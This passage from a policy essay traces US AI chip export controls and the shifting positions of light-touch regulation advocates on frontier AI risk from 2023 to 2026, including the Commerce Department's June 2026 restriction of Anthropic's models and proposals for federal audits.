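Andreessen Horowitz and R Street are harder to classify. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, but his remedy was for American AI to win everywhere, eventually including inside China. That sounds more like an argument for selling chips to China than for requiring export licenses. In a 2023 R Street study, Thierer questioned whether governments can control computing power at all.

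The argument for chip controls based on catastrophic risk comes mainly from outside this group. According to Rhodium, Anthropic believes that AI which builds its own successors could be dangerous enough to justify slowing down. The United States could reasonably slow down only if China did too, so Anthropic wants the strictest possible controls on chips. Others support the same licensing rules because they want the United States to win the AI race, which is nearly the opposite reason.

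### Citizens and rival states

An advocate of permissionless innovation can defend export controls on the grounds that a government owes freedom to its own citizens, not to rival states. No American needs permission to buy ten thousand H200s and train a model in Ohio. Correcting harm after it occurs also fails against a foreign army, since no American court can make it pay damages. On Shavell's account, being unable to collect damages is a good reason to act in advance.

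The defence is strongest for sales to the Chinese military. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wants much more AI regulation, said she had not met a single American of either party who thought the Chinese military should use American AI against the United States. She added that this was true whatever people thought of AI regulation in general (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She is probably right, but people who agree with her still disagree about whether selling chips to Chinese companies helps the military.

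The controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese maker of translation software needs the same permission as a Chinese arms manufacturer. Supporters can fairly reply that the Chinese government can order any company to share what it has, and that no foreigner could check. But this reasoning requires the buyer to prove that it is harmless, a burden of proof these supporters reject at home.

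The controls also restrict Americans. Nvidia is an American company, and a libertarian would normally say it has a right to sell to anyone it likes. A data-centre operator in Singapore that buys Nvidia's chips now has to find out who owns its customers. At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". A power over exports can also affect users at home. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the government used such a power in June 2026 to take two American models offline for 18 days.

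Supporting the controls also weakens one of the most common arguments against safety rules. Marc Hyden of R Street, among others, fears that slowing American AI would give China the lead. But if the controls leave the United States with many times China's computing power, American companies could give up some of that lead to test their models. A supporter of the controls could answer that a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models, since a skilled laboratory can get better results from fewer chips. That is true, but it is also a reason to expect less from the controls.

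### Tracking computing power

Chip controls depend on a government being able to track computing power, which Thierer doubted in 2023. Governments have kept adding computing power, as he expected. But he was discussing a pause that would apply to everyone, and the United States has been willing to restrict a rival's computing power while expanding its own. He also cited the view that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. That view has held up less well, because nobody trains frontier models that way.

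If the US Bureau of Industry and Security can track a shipment of chips to a warehouse in Malaysia, it can also find a hundred thousand chips in Tennessee. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where they are authorised to be. The same technology would help a regulator identify which American companies were training the largest models. Supporters of export controls can still argue that domestic rules on training are costly or open to abuse, but not that such rules are impossible to enforce.

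### The comparison with uranium

People who want tight control of AI chips often compare them to uranium. Both are physical, expensive, and come from a small number of plants, and a government can keep a dangerous project from starting by denying it that one input.

The blogger thedavidsj, who helped advise the US government on the chip controls, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that the comparison between AI chips and uranium fails. Large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. An inspector can check that a power station's uranium stays in the reactor, and nobody has to watch what people do with the electricity. AI chips do thousands of jobs, so a government that wanted to prevent only the dangerous ones would have to watch everyone who used the chips. The blogger spent months looking for a technical way to detect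 dangerous uses without invading everyone's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

This is a strong argument against controlling what people compute, but export controls mostly govern where the chips go. BIS doesn't need to know whether a Chinese company is translating novels or designing missiles, because it refuses the chips either way. The blogger accepts this, and considers some export controls and customer checks justifiable. The November rule is closer to what he fears because data centres must now ask who their customers are and how much computing power they use, though not what they use it for.

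Chips also differ from uranium in how much harm a small quantity can do. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a possible bomb, so even a small theft could be a disaster. No number of chips is dangerous in itself, and the 760 H200s in the November rule only mark the point where officials want to look more closely. That makes the case for controlling chips weaker than the case for controlling uranium. But it also means that chip controls might work tolerably well despite leaks that would make uranium controls hopeless, because a smuggler who gets a few thousand chips into China has narrowed the gap only slightly.

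### What the controls have achieved

China has far less computing power than the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

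The researchers couldn't see the chips, so they estimated the buildings' power capacity from cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred which chips were inside from figures for Huawei's sales. Their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They were also comparing two sites rather than two countries. In an earlier, broader Epoch AI estimate, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they attribute much of its difficulty in catching up to export controls.

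But Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, so its small size is better evidence for the controls on chip-making equipment, which limit what Chinese factories can produce, than for the ban on selling finished Nvidia chips to China. An advocate could consistently support the equipment controls and oppose the ban.

Chinese companies seem to be adapting. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster version of its chip roadmap, in which it plans more powerful chips and systems that link far more of them together. This somewhat supports Huang's warning that the controls push China towards self-reliance. But a roadmap is only a plan, and Somala and Bye still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

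Smuggling is the clearest failure of the export controls. At the December hearing, Huang said publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, after denying it for years (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He attributed the smuggling to the supply chain, which he said is very complicated because Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers and sell those on (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

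Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation for diverting chips to China and denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. The Commerce Department didn't add the company to its own list of restricted companies until November 2026. Lack of money may explain some of the weak enforcement. City Journal notes that the hardware in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

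*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have leaked to China. That is roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, though the two don't measure power in quite the same way. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, China has much more computing power than its own chips would suggest, and Thierer's doubts were partly justified. But buyers wouldn't pay smugglers if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, so the smuggling is also evidence that the controls are hurting China.

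Rhodium tried to estimate how much enforcement matters. Its table compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China rents American chips through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
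| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they help test Sacks and Huang's argument that selling to China keeps its chip industry small and strict controls make it grow. If they are right, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027. IFP doubts that sales would hold back Chinese production, because Beijing can order companies to buy Chinese chips and has already blocked imports of the H20.

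The case for loosening is stronger if a few years' lead doesn't matter much. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* relied on evidence that AI progress had plateaued, but the models of 2026 have made that evidence out of date. A more durable objection comes from Wessner (2026), whose *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* concludes that the controls can slow China but can't secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

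## How did positions on catastrophic AI risk change between 2023 and 2026?

Advocates of light-touch regulation changed their views on AI rules more than their views on the danger. In 2023, almost all of them opposed any special law for frontier models. By the summer of 2026, several were asking Congress to pass one. This was partly because a Republican administration that had promised to leave AI alone had just forced an American company to withdraw its two best models.

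A person can come to support such a law in three ways. They may change their mind about the danger. They may see the danger as before but come to accept a policy tool, such as testing or audits. Or their views may stay the same while the politics change, as when someone who dislikes all AI laws backs one federal law to get rid of many state ones.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's letter asks laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models |
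| May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a federal licensing agency |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's order |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws; the White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
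| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to federal testing |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By late June 2026 | Two members of Congress propose the draft Great American AI Act |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws its restrictions |
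| August 2026 | The administration reportedly completes its testing framework but doesn't publish it |

### The pause letter and licensing, 2023

Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. His proposal was a more serious challenge to permissionless innovation than the pause letter, because Congress could have enacted it.

Advocates rejected both ideas. Ronald Bailey covered Altman's testimony in Reason under a headline about an "FDA-style agency", and the magazine opposed such an agency in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. Thierer and Neil Chilson co-wrote an attack on licensing the same year. In June, Andreessen published his essay calling the fear of killer AI a category error.

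Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on 10 July that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive because they would concentrate power. This concern about concentrated power became one of the advocates' main arguments in 2026, when they could cite an actual case.

Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, but nobody needed a licence to release a model. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

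### SB 1047, 2024

California came closer than Congress to regulating catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

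Ball attacked the first version within days in a newsletter essay, "California's Effort to Strangle AI". Thierer also opposed the bill, and a16z campaigned hard against it, arguing that it would punish start-ups and developers of open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

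Opponents of SB 1047 may still have thought a catastrophe was possible. The bill combined a duty of care, audits and a shutdown requirement, and someone could reject the combination while accepting one of the parts.

### State laws and SB 53, 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Thierer had proposed a "learning period" of this kind in 2024. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision from the bill. The provision would have blocked laws on hiring software and chatbots as well as on frontier safety, so support for it is poor evidence of a person's views on catastrophic risk.

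When Dean Ball published his proposal for optional private certification in April 2025, he held posts at Mercatus, the Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom, which promotes this kind of private oversight. He then joined the White House science office and drafted most of the AI Action Plan, which came out in July. The plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy, but Ball also wrote some of his concerns about catastrophic risk into it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from June 2026, he said he had written the plan both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials a year or so later, when stronger models would have alarmed them and they might reread it.

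Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener had dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. The law mostly requires disclosure, and it includes the whistleblower protection that Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) mentions.

This won Ball over. In August, shortly after he left the White House, he wrote that the bill's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. But he still wanted to block other state laws. His own draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combined transparency for frontier developers with a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he had focused on the risk of states overregulating AI almost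 from the start.

Ball opposed SB 1047 and later approved of SB 53, but this doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because SB 53 required much less. His views on the danger may also have shifted a little. In June 2026 he said he had been arguing for nearly two years that it was a mistake to play down catastrophic risk, which means he began making that argument some months after he attacked SB 1047.

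a16z was less impressed. Its head of government affairs praised SB 53's treatment of start-ups but objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which is the firm's usual complaint. The White House went further. A draft executive order that leaked in November dismissed the possibility of catastrophe as a "purely speculative suspicion".

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress on 18 September to act promptly on a national framework. He wanted to stop the states from making their own AI rules, but he also wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee frontier safety. In 2023 he had been much more doubtful that governments could control the technology. He testified before the most alarming models appeared, so they can't explain his change.

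At the end of 2025, Ball still thought it was too early for most rules, but in an 80,000 Hours interview on 10 December he called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously" (Wiblin, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, 2025).

The White House's national policy framework of March 2026 did little to change positions on catastrophic risk. It asked Congress to override state laws, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* approved of most of the framework. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz complained that the framework would replace the most important state laws with essentially nothing, since it mentioned catastrophic risks only as national security concerns.

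### Mythos and the May proposals, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing catastrophic AI risks.

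The shift took time. Ball recounted in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that David Sacks at first suggested Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, argued that the same abilities would soon appear in other companies' models. A few weeks later, Sacks said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised the company for letting ordinary defenders use it.

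In early May, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Kevin Hassett, a Trump economic adviser, said on television that models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Three years after Altman's testimony, a government that most advocates of permissionless innovation had welcomed was raising an idea they had fought.

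Thierer and Chilson objected at once. In a POLITICO newsletter that the advocacy group Encode reposted, Thierer said that America's approach to computing had always been "much more ex-post and responsive in character". He also raised the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from requiring approval before publication. A model's output is at least partly speech, so licensing models might amount to censorship. Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned of a false sense of security, because laboratory tests can't cover everything people will do with a general-purpose technology.

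Daniel Lyons made a similar argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute on 8 May. He pointed out that developers still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He saw no way for officials to certify a model as safe if its developers can't do that. His argument is convincing about safety in general but weaker about a specific ability such as hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute already tests.

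But most of these critics accepted voluntary testing. On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier. Chilson supported the agreements because the government knows things about foreign adversaries and its own systems that companies don't. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) asked Congress to give CAISI more money. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also accepted voluntary tests but feared that an administration with a veto could extract concessions from companies, including over what their models may say.

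That day, Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who also writes for the Cato Institute, proposed their own voluntary testing scheme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026). They said it was unclear what legal authority would let a president require testing.

### "Before Leviathan Wakes"

Also on 5 May, Ball, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, published *Before Leviathan Wakes*, his most personal account of his views. Five months earlier he had been telling people to wait, but he now wrote that the potential for catastrophe was "not hypothetical", because AI systems already existed that might let criminals attack hospitals, banks and power plants.

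He gave four reasons for supporting some regulation. The first three were that catastrophes are very bad, that defending people against them is a central purpose of the state, and that companies have little incentive to prevent harms larger than they could pay for. The fourth, which he thought might be the most important, was that national security officials would never ignore a technology that could serve as a weapon. He feared that once they understood it, they would try to keep it for themselves. He argued that libertarians who denied the danger were therefore only briefly delaying the state's involvement, and would do better to help define its role while it was still small.

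This last argument is a prediction about officials that would hold even if their fears were exaggerated, so someone could accept it without worrying about AI at all. Ball quoted Tyler Cowen of Mercatus, who had recently called for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that would give governments some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much. Cowen is one of the best-known defenders of free markets, so his call is striking, but it reflects changed politics more than a new belief about the danger.

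Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), answered Ball on the same day in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026). He agreed that risks in cybersecurity and biology are hard to dismiss, but he disliked Ball's remedy of private bodies that verify whether developers are safe. He argued that such bodies would need licences, access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the state would still be in charge through intermediaries. The companies would also pay the people who judged them, a conflict of interest that Stout compared to that of the credit-rating agencies.

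He suggested instead monitoring who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on customers. His suggestion was tentative, but it comes close to a duty to look for misuse, which few other advocates have been willing to consider.

### The executive order and the Commerce letter

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency would secretly test models' hacking abilities and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help select. Under Section 3(c), none of this could be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,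 or permitting requirement".

Trump dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after companies complained that it would slow them down in competition with China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions about who qualified could still turn into a gatekeeping system.

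On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a partial jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. According to Ball, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, but it did not. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable or Mythos. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had shut both models off for everyone.

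Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Lawfare reports that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether the law allows this. The Harvard Law Review discussed the unsettled question of whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply.

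The official reasons also varied. Lutnick wrote in the letter, which Reuters (2026) saw, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Other accounts focused on the jailbreak, and later ones on Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean telecommunications company access.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then OpenAI had also agreed, under pressure, to limit a release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default".

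### Does the United States now have de facto licensing?

No statute requires a licence to release an AI model, and the June order explicitly says it does not create such a requirement. The argument that a licensing system exists anyway rests on two events. Anthropic released a model without the government's explicit approval and lost the right to offer it. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its model when officials asked. A developer that saw both events would conclude that it had better ask the government before releasing a model, and a rule that everyone must ask first is effectively a licensing requirement.

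Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. On 16 June he wrote in *Leviathan Waking* that in practice "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". Ten days later, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he added that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get one. He expected officials to say no because, without a safety standard, an official would take the blame if an approval went wrong but risk little by refusing.

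People with very different politics reached the same conclusion. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the administration's framework voluntary in name only. It noted that officials had reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described an ad hoc system of interventions in particular companies, without written rules.

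However, the government has forced only one company to withdraw a model, and it relented in less than three weeks. Both companies have since released stronger models to the public. That suggests officials either approve models fairly quickly or don't insist on approving all of them. Outsiders can't tell which because the framework is still secret. That uncertainty supports the critics, since a company that doesn't know whether it needs permission will usually behave as if it does.

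### Why supporters of testing object

Many of the strongest objections came from people who wanted the government to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They objected to government power without published rules.

Writing for Cato the day after the letter, Frazier (2026) made this case in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. He argued that people should be able to know the rules in advance, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. On the last point, he cited Sacks's observation that other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities. If Fable was too dangerous to export, the Commerce Department should have written to those companies too. Frazier concluded that Congress should pass a framework for governing AI. Anthropic took much the same view, saying that the government should be able to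 block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

Ball compared the situation to a country with a drug industry and no FDA, where officials boast of their restraint until a drug puts a few patients in hospital, then ban it indefinitely. He does not want an FDA for AI, but the real FDA can refuse a drug only on grounds that Congress has set, and it must explain its decision in writing and allow appeals. Anthropic had none of those protections. An informal licence can therefore be worse for a company than a formal one, which is an uncomfortable result for people who spent three years opposing formal licences.

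The lack of rules also makes retaliation easy. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. This quarrel may have caused the June letter, though nobody can show that it did. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and thought the danger especially great for a product people use to express themselves.

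The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* added the practical objection that inspectors can track physical goods, but anyone can open an account with an AI company, hide their location and forward the model's answers to a friend abroad. It also noted that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, which the government had left alone.

R Street is right that the June letter could not keep foreigners out while letting Americans in, but it did switch a model off within hours. A government can therefore remove a frontier model from the entire world in one evening, as long as the company has kept the weights on its own servers. This weakens Thierer's 2023 claim that controls like those on uranium can't work on AI, and it helps explain why libertarians fear such controls.

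Ball's remaining objections concern safety and money. He thinks companies can learn to make good safeguards only by watching many people use them, much as Wildavsky thought engineers learn from early models of a machine. Anthropic had made Fable's safeguards too strict in places, and public use would have helped the company improve them. Defenders also lose a tool when the government withdraws a model. A developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a one-month delay shortens it by a quarter.

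He was also alarmed that the NSA would use standards nobody could disclose to test models the public didn't know existed. Advocates had asked for testing by CAISI, a civilian body that publishes some of its work, but the government assigned it to the NSA, the agency they trusted least. Ball wrote that the administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and dismissed him within days, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under orders to stop work.

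### Auditors and the Great American AI Act

Ball proposed to replace this arrangement with private auditors. California, New York and Illinois already require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and he would make that a federal requirement. Government-licensed auditors would then check whether developers follow their plans and how they use AI internally to build its successors. He would regulate the developer instead of the model, as he and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed in their 2025 Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

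In April 2025 he had wanted developers to be free to decline certification. Now he wrote that governments could require it of the largest laboratories, or could reward it with protection from lawsuits or with government contracts. He answered the complaint that auditors would only be checking a company against its own plan by saying that nobody yet knows how to write a better standard and that auditors would learn. He did not answer Stout's objection about who pays the auditors.

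Ball had an interest in the outcome because he had announced that he would soon join OpenAI to lead a frontier AI policy team, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all shown some support for outside audits. He said the essay did not represent OpenAI's view. The core of the proposal was more than a year old by then, so the new job can't explain it, but the job is a reason to read his account of the companies' difficulties with some care.

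Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just proposed something similar in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the draft as covering transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. Ball called it imperfect but a giant leap. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Before the draft came out, a coalition including Encode had been petitioning Trahan not to support a ban on state laws.

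Support for a bill is poor evidence of what someone believes. A person could support the draft because they fear a cyberattack, fear Lutnick's letters, or want to get rid of California's laws.

### Who changed, and about what

| | Earlier position | Later position | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Opposed SB 1047 (February 2024); wanted optional certification (April 2025) | Audits for the largest developers, perhaps compulsory (June 2026) | The instrument, and his view of how soon it was needed |
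| Adam Thierer | Against a pause and licensing (2023) | Federal oversight of frontier safety (September 2025), but no pre-approval (May 2026) | The instrument |
| a16z | No new rule until someone identifies a new harmful use (2023) | Federal testing for the most dangerous abilities | The instrument, slightly |
| Reason | Against an FDA for AI | Fear of superintelligence makes AI less safe | Nothing |
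| AEI | Against government vetting (Lyons, May 2026) | Manage risks in frontier models and in industries (Howell, December 2026) | Different authors, so no clear change |
| David Sacks | Anthropic cries wolf (April 2026) | Other companies' models can do the same (June 2026) | Nothing |
| White House | Catastrophe is a "speculative suspicion" (November 2025) | Case-by-case control over releases (June 2026) | Belief about cyberattacks, and the people in charge |

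The White House is the clearest case of a new belief about the danger, but the officials there changed as well as the opinions. Ball wrote that most of the officials making decisions in June had not worked on AI policy a year earlier. An administration can reverse itself this way without anyone changing their mind. The new belief also did not extend to every danger. The June order dealt almost entirely with computer attacks, and Trump was still calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

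Ball changed his conclusions more than his beliefs. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected models with frightening hacking abilities in late 2025 or early 2026, which is about when they came. He therefore had no need to revise his forecast, but he may have decided that it was time to act. Officials' behaviour gave him a second reason to change his conclusions. He recalled that even committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry had come to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration used its raw power against them, and he thought the same was happening in AI.

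Some former allies criticised those who warned of catastrophic risk. Ball had written a New York Times op-ed with Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser on AI, in favour of guardrails against such risk. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* treats Ball's position as a sign of the dilemmas AI creates for free-market conservatives. According to Ball, Andreessen blamed the June crackdown on the people who had warned about the risks. Ball replied that the warnings were meant to prevent this sort of overreaction, and that progress in AI had driven the government's actions. OpenAI's experience supports him, since the company had no comparable feud with the administration but still had to limit GPT-5.6.

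Some advocates were using harsher language by the autumn. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman wrote in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published on 28 September, that it contained "some of the most radical interventions ever proposed" in American legislation. Thierer's language was stronger than it had been about SB 53, but the Sanders-Casar bill would give the government far more control. His objection is consistent with his request in June for a balanced law on frontier safety.

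The November elections may show how strong the new support for a federal law is. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, published on 4 November, R Street scholars including Thierer wrote that voters had delivered a decisive shift in Washington. Advocates asked for a statute when the alternative was executive action such as the unexplained letter sent on a Friday evening. A Congress with more Democrats could offer a stricter statute than they had in mind, and those who only wanted protection from the executive branch would then have little reason to accept it.
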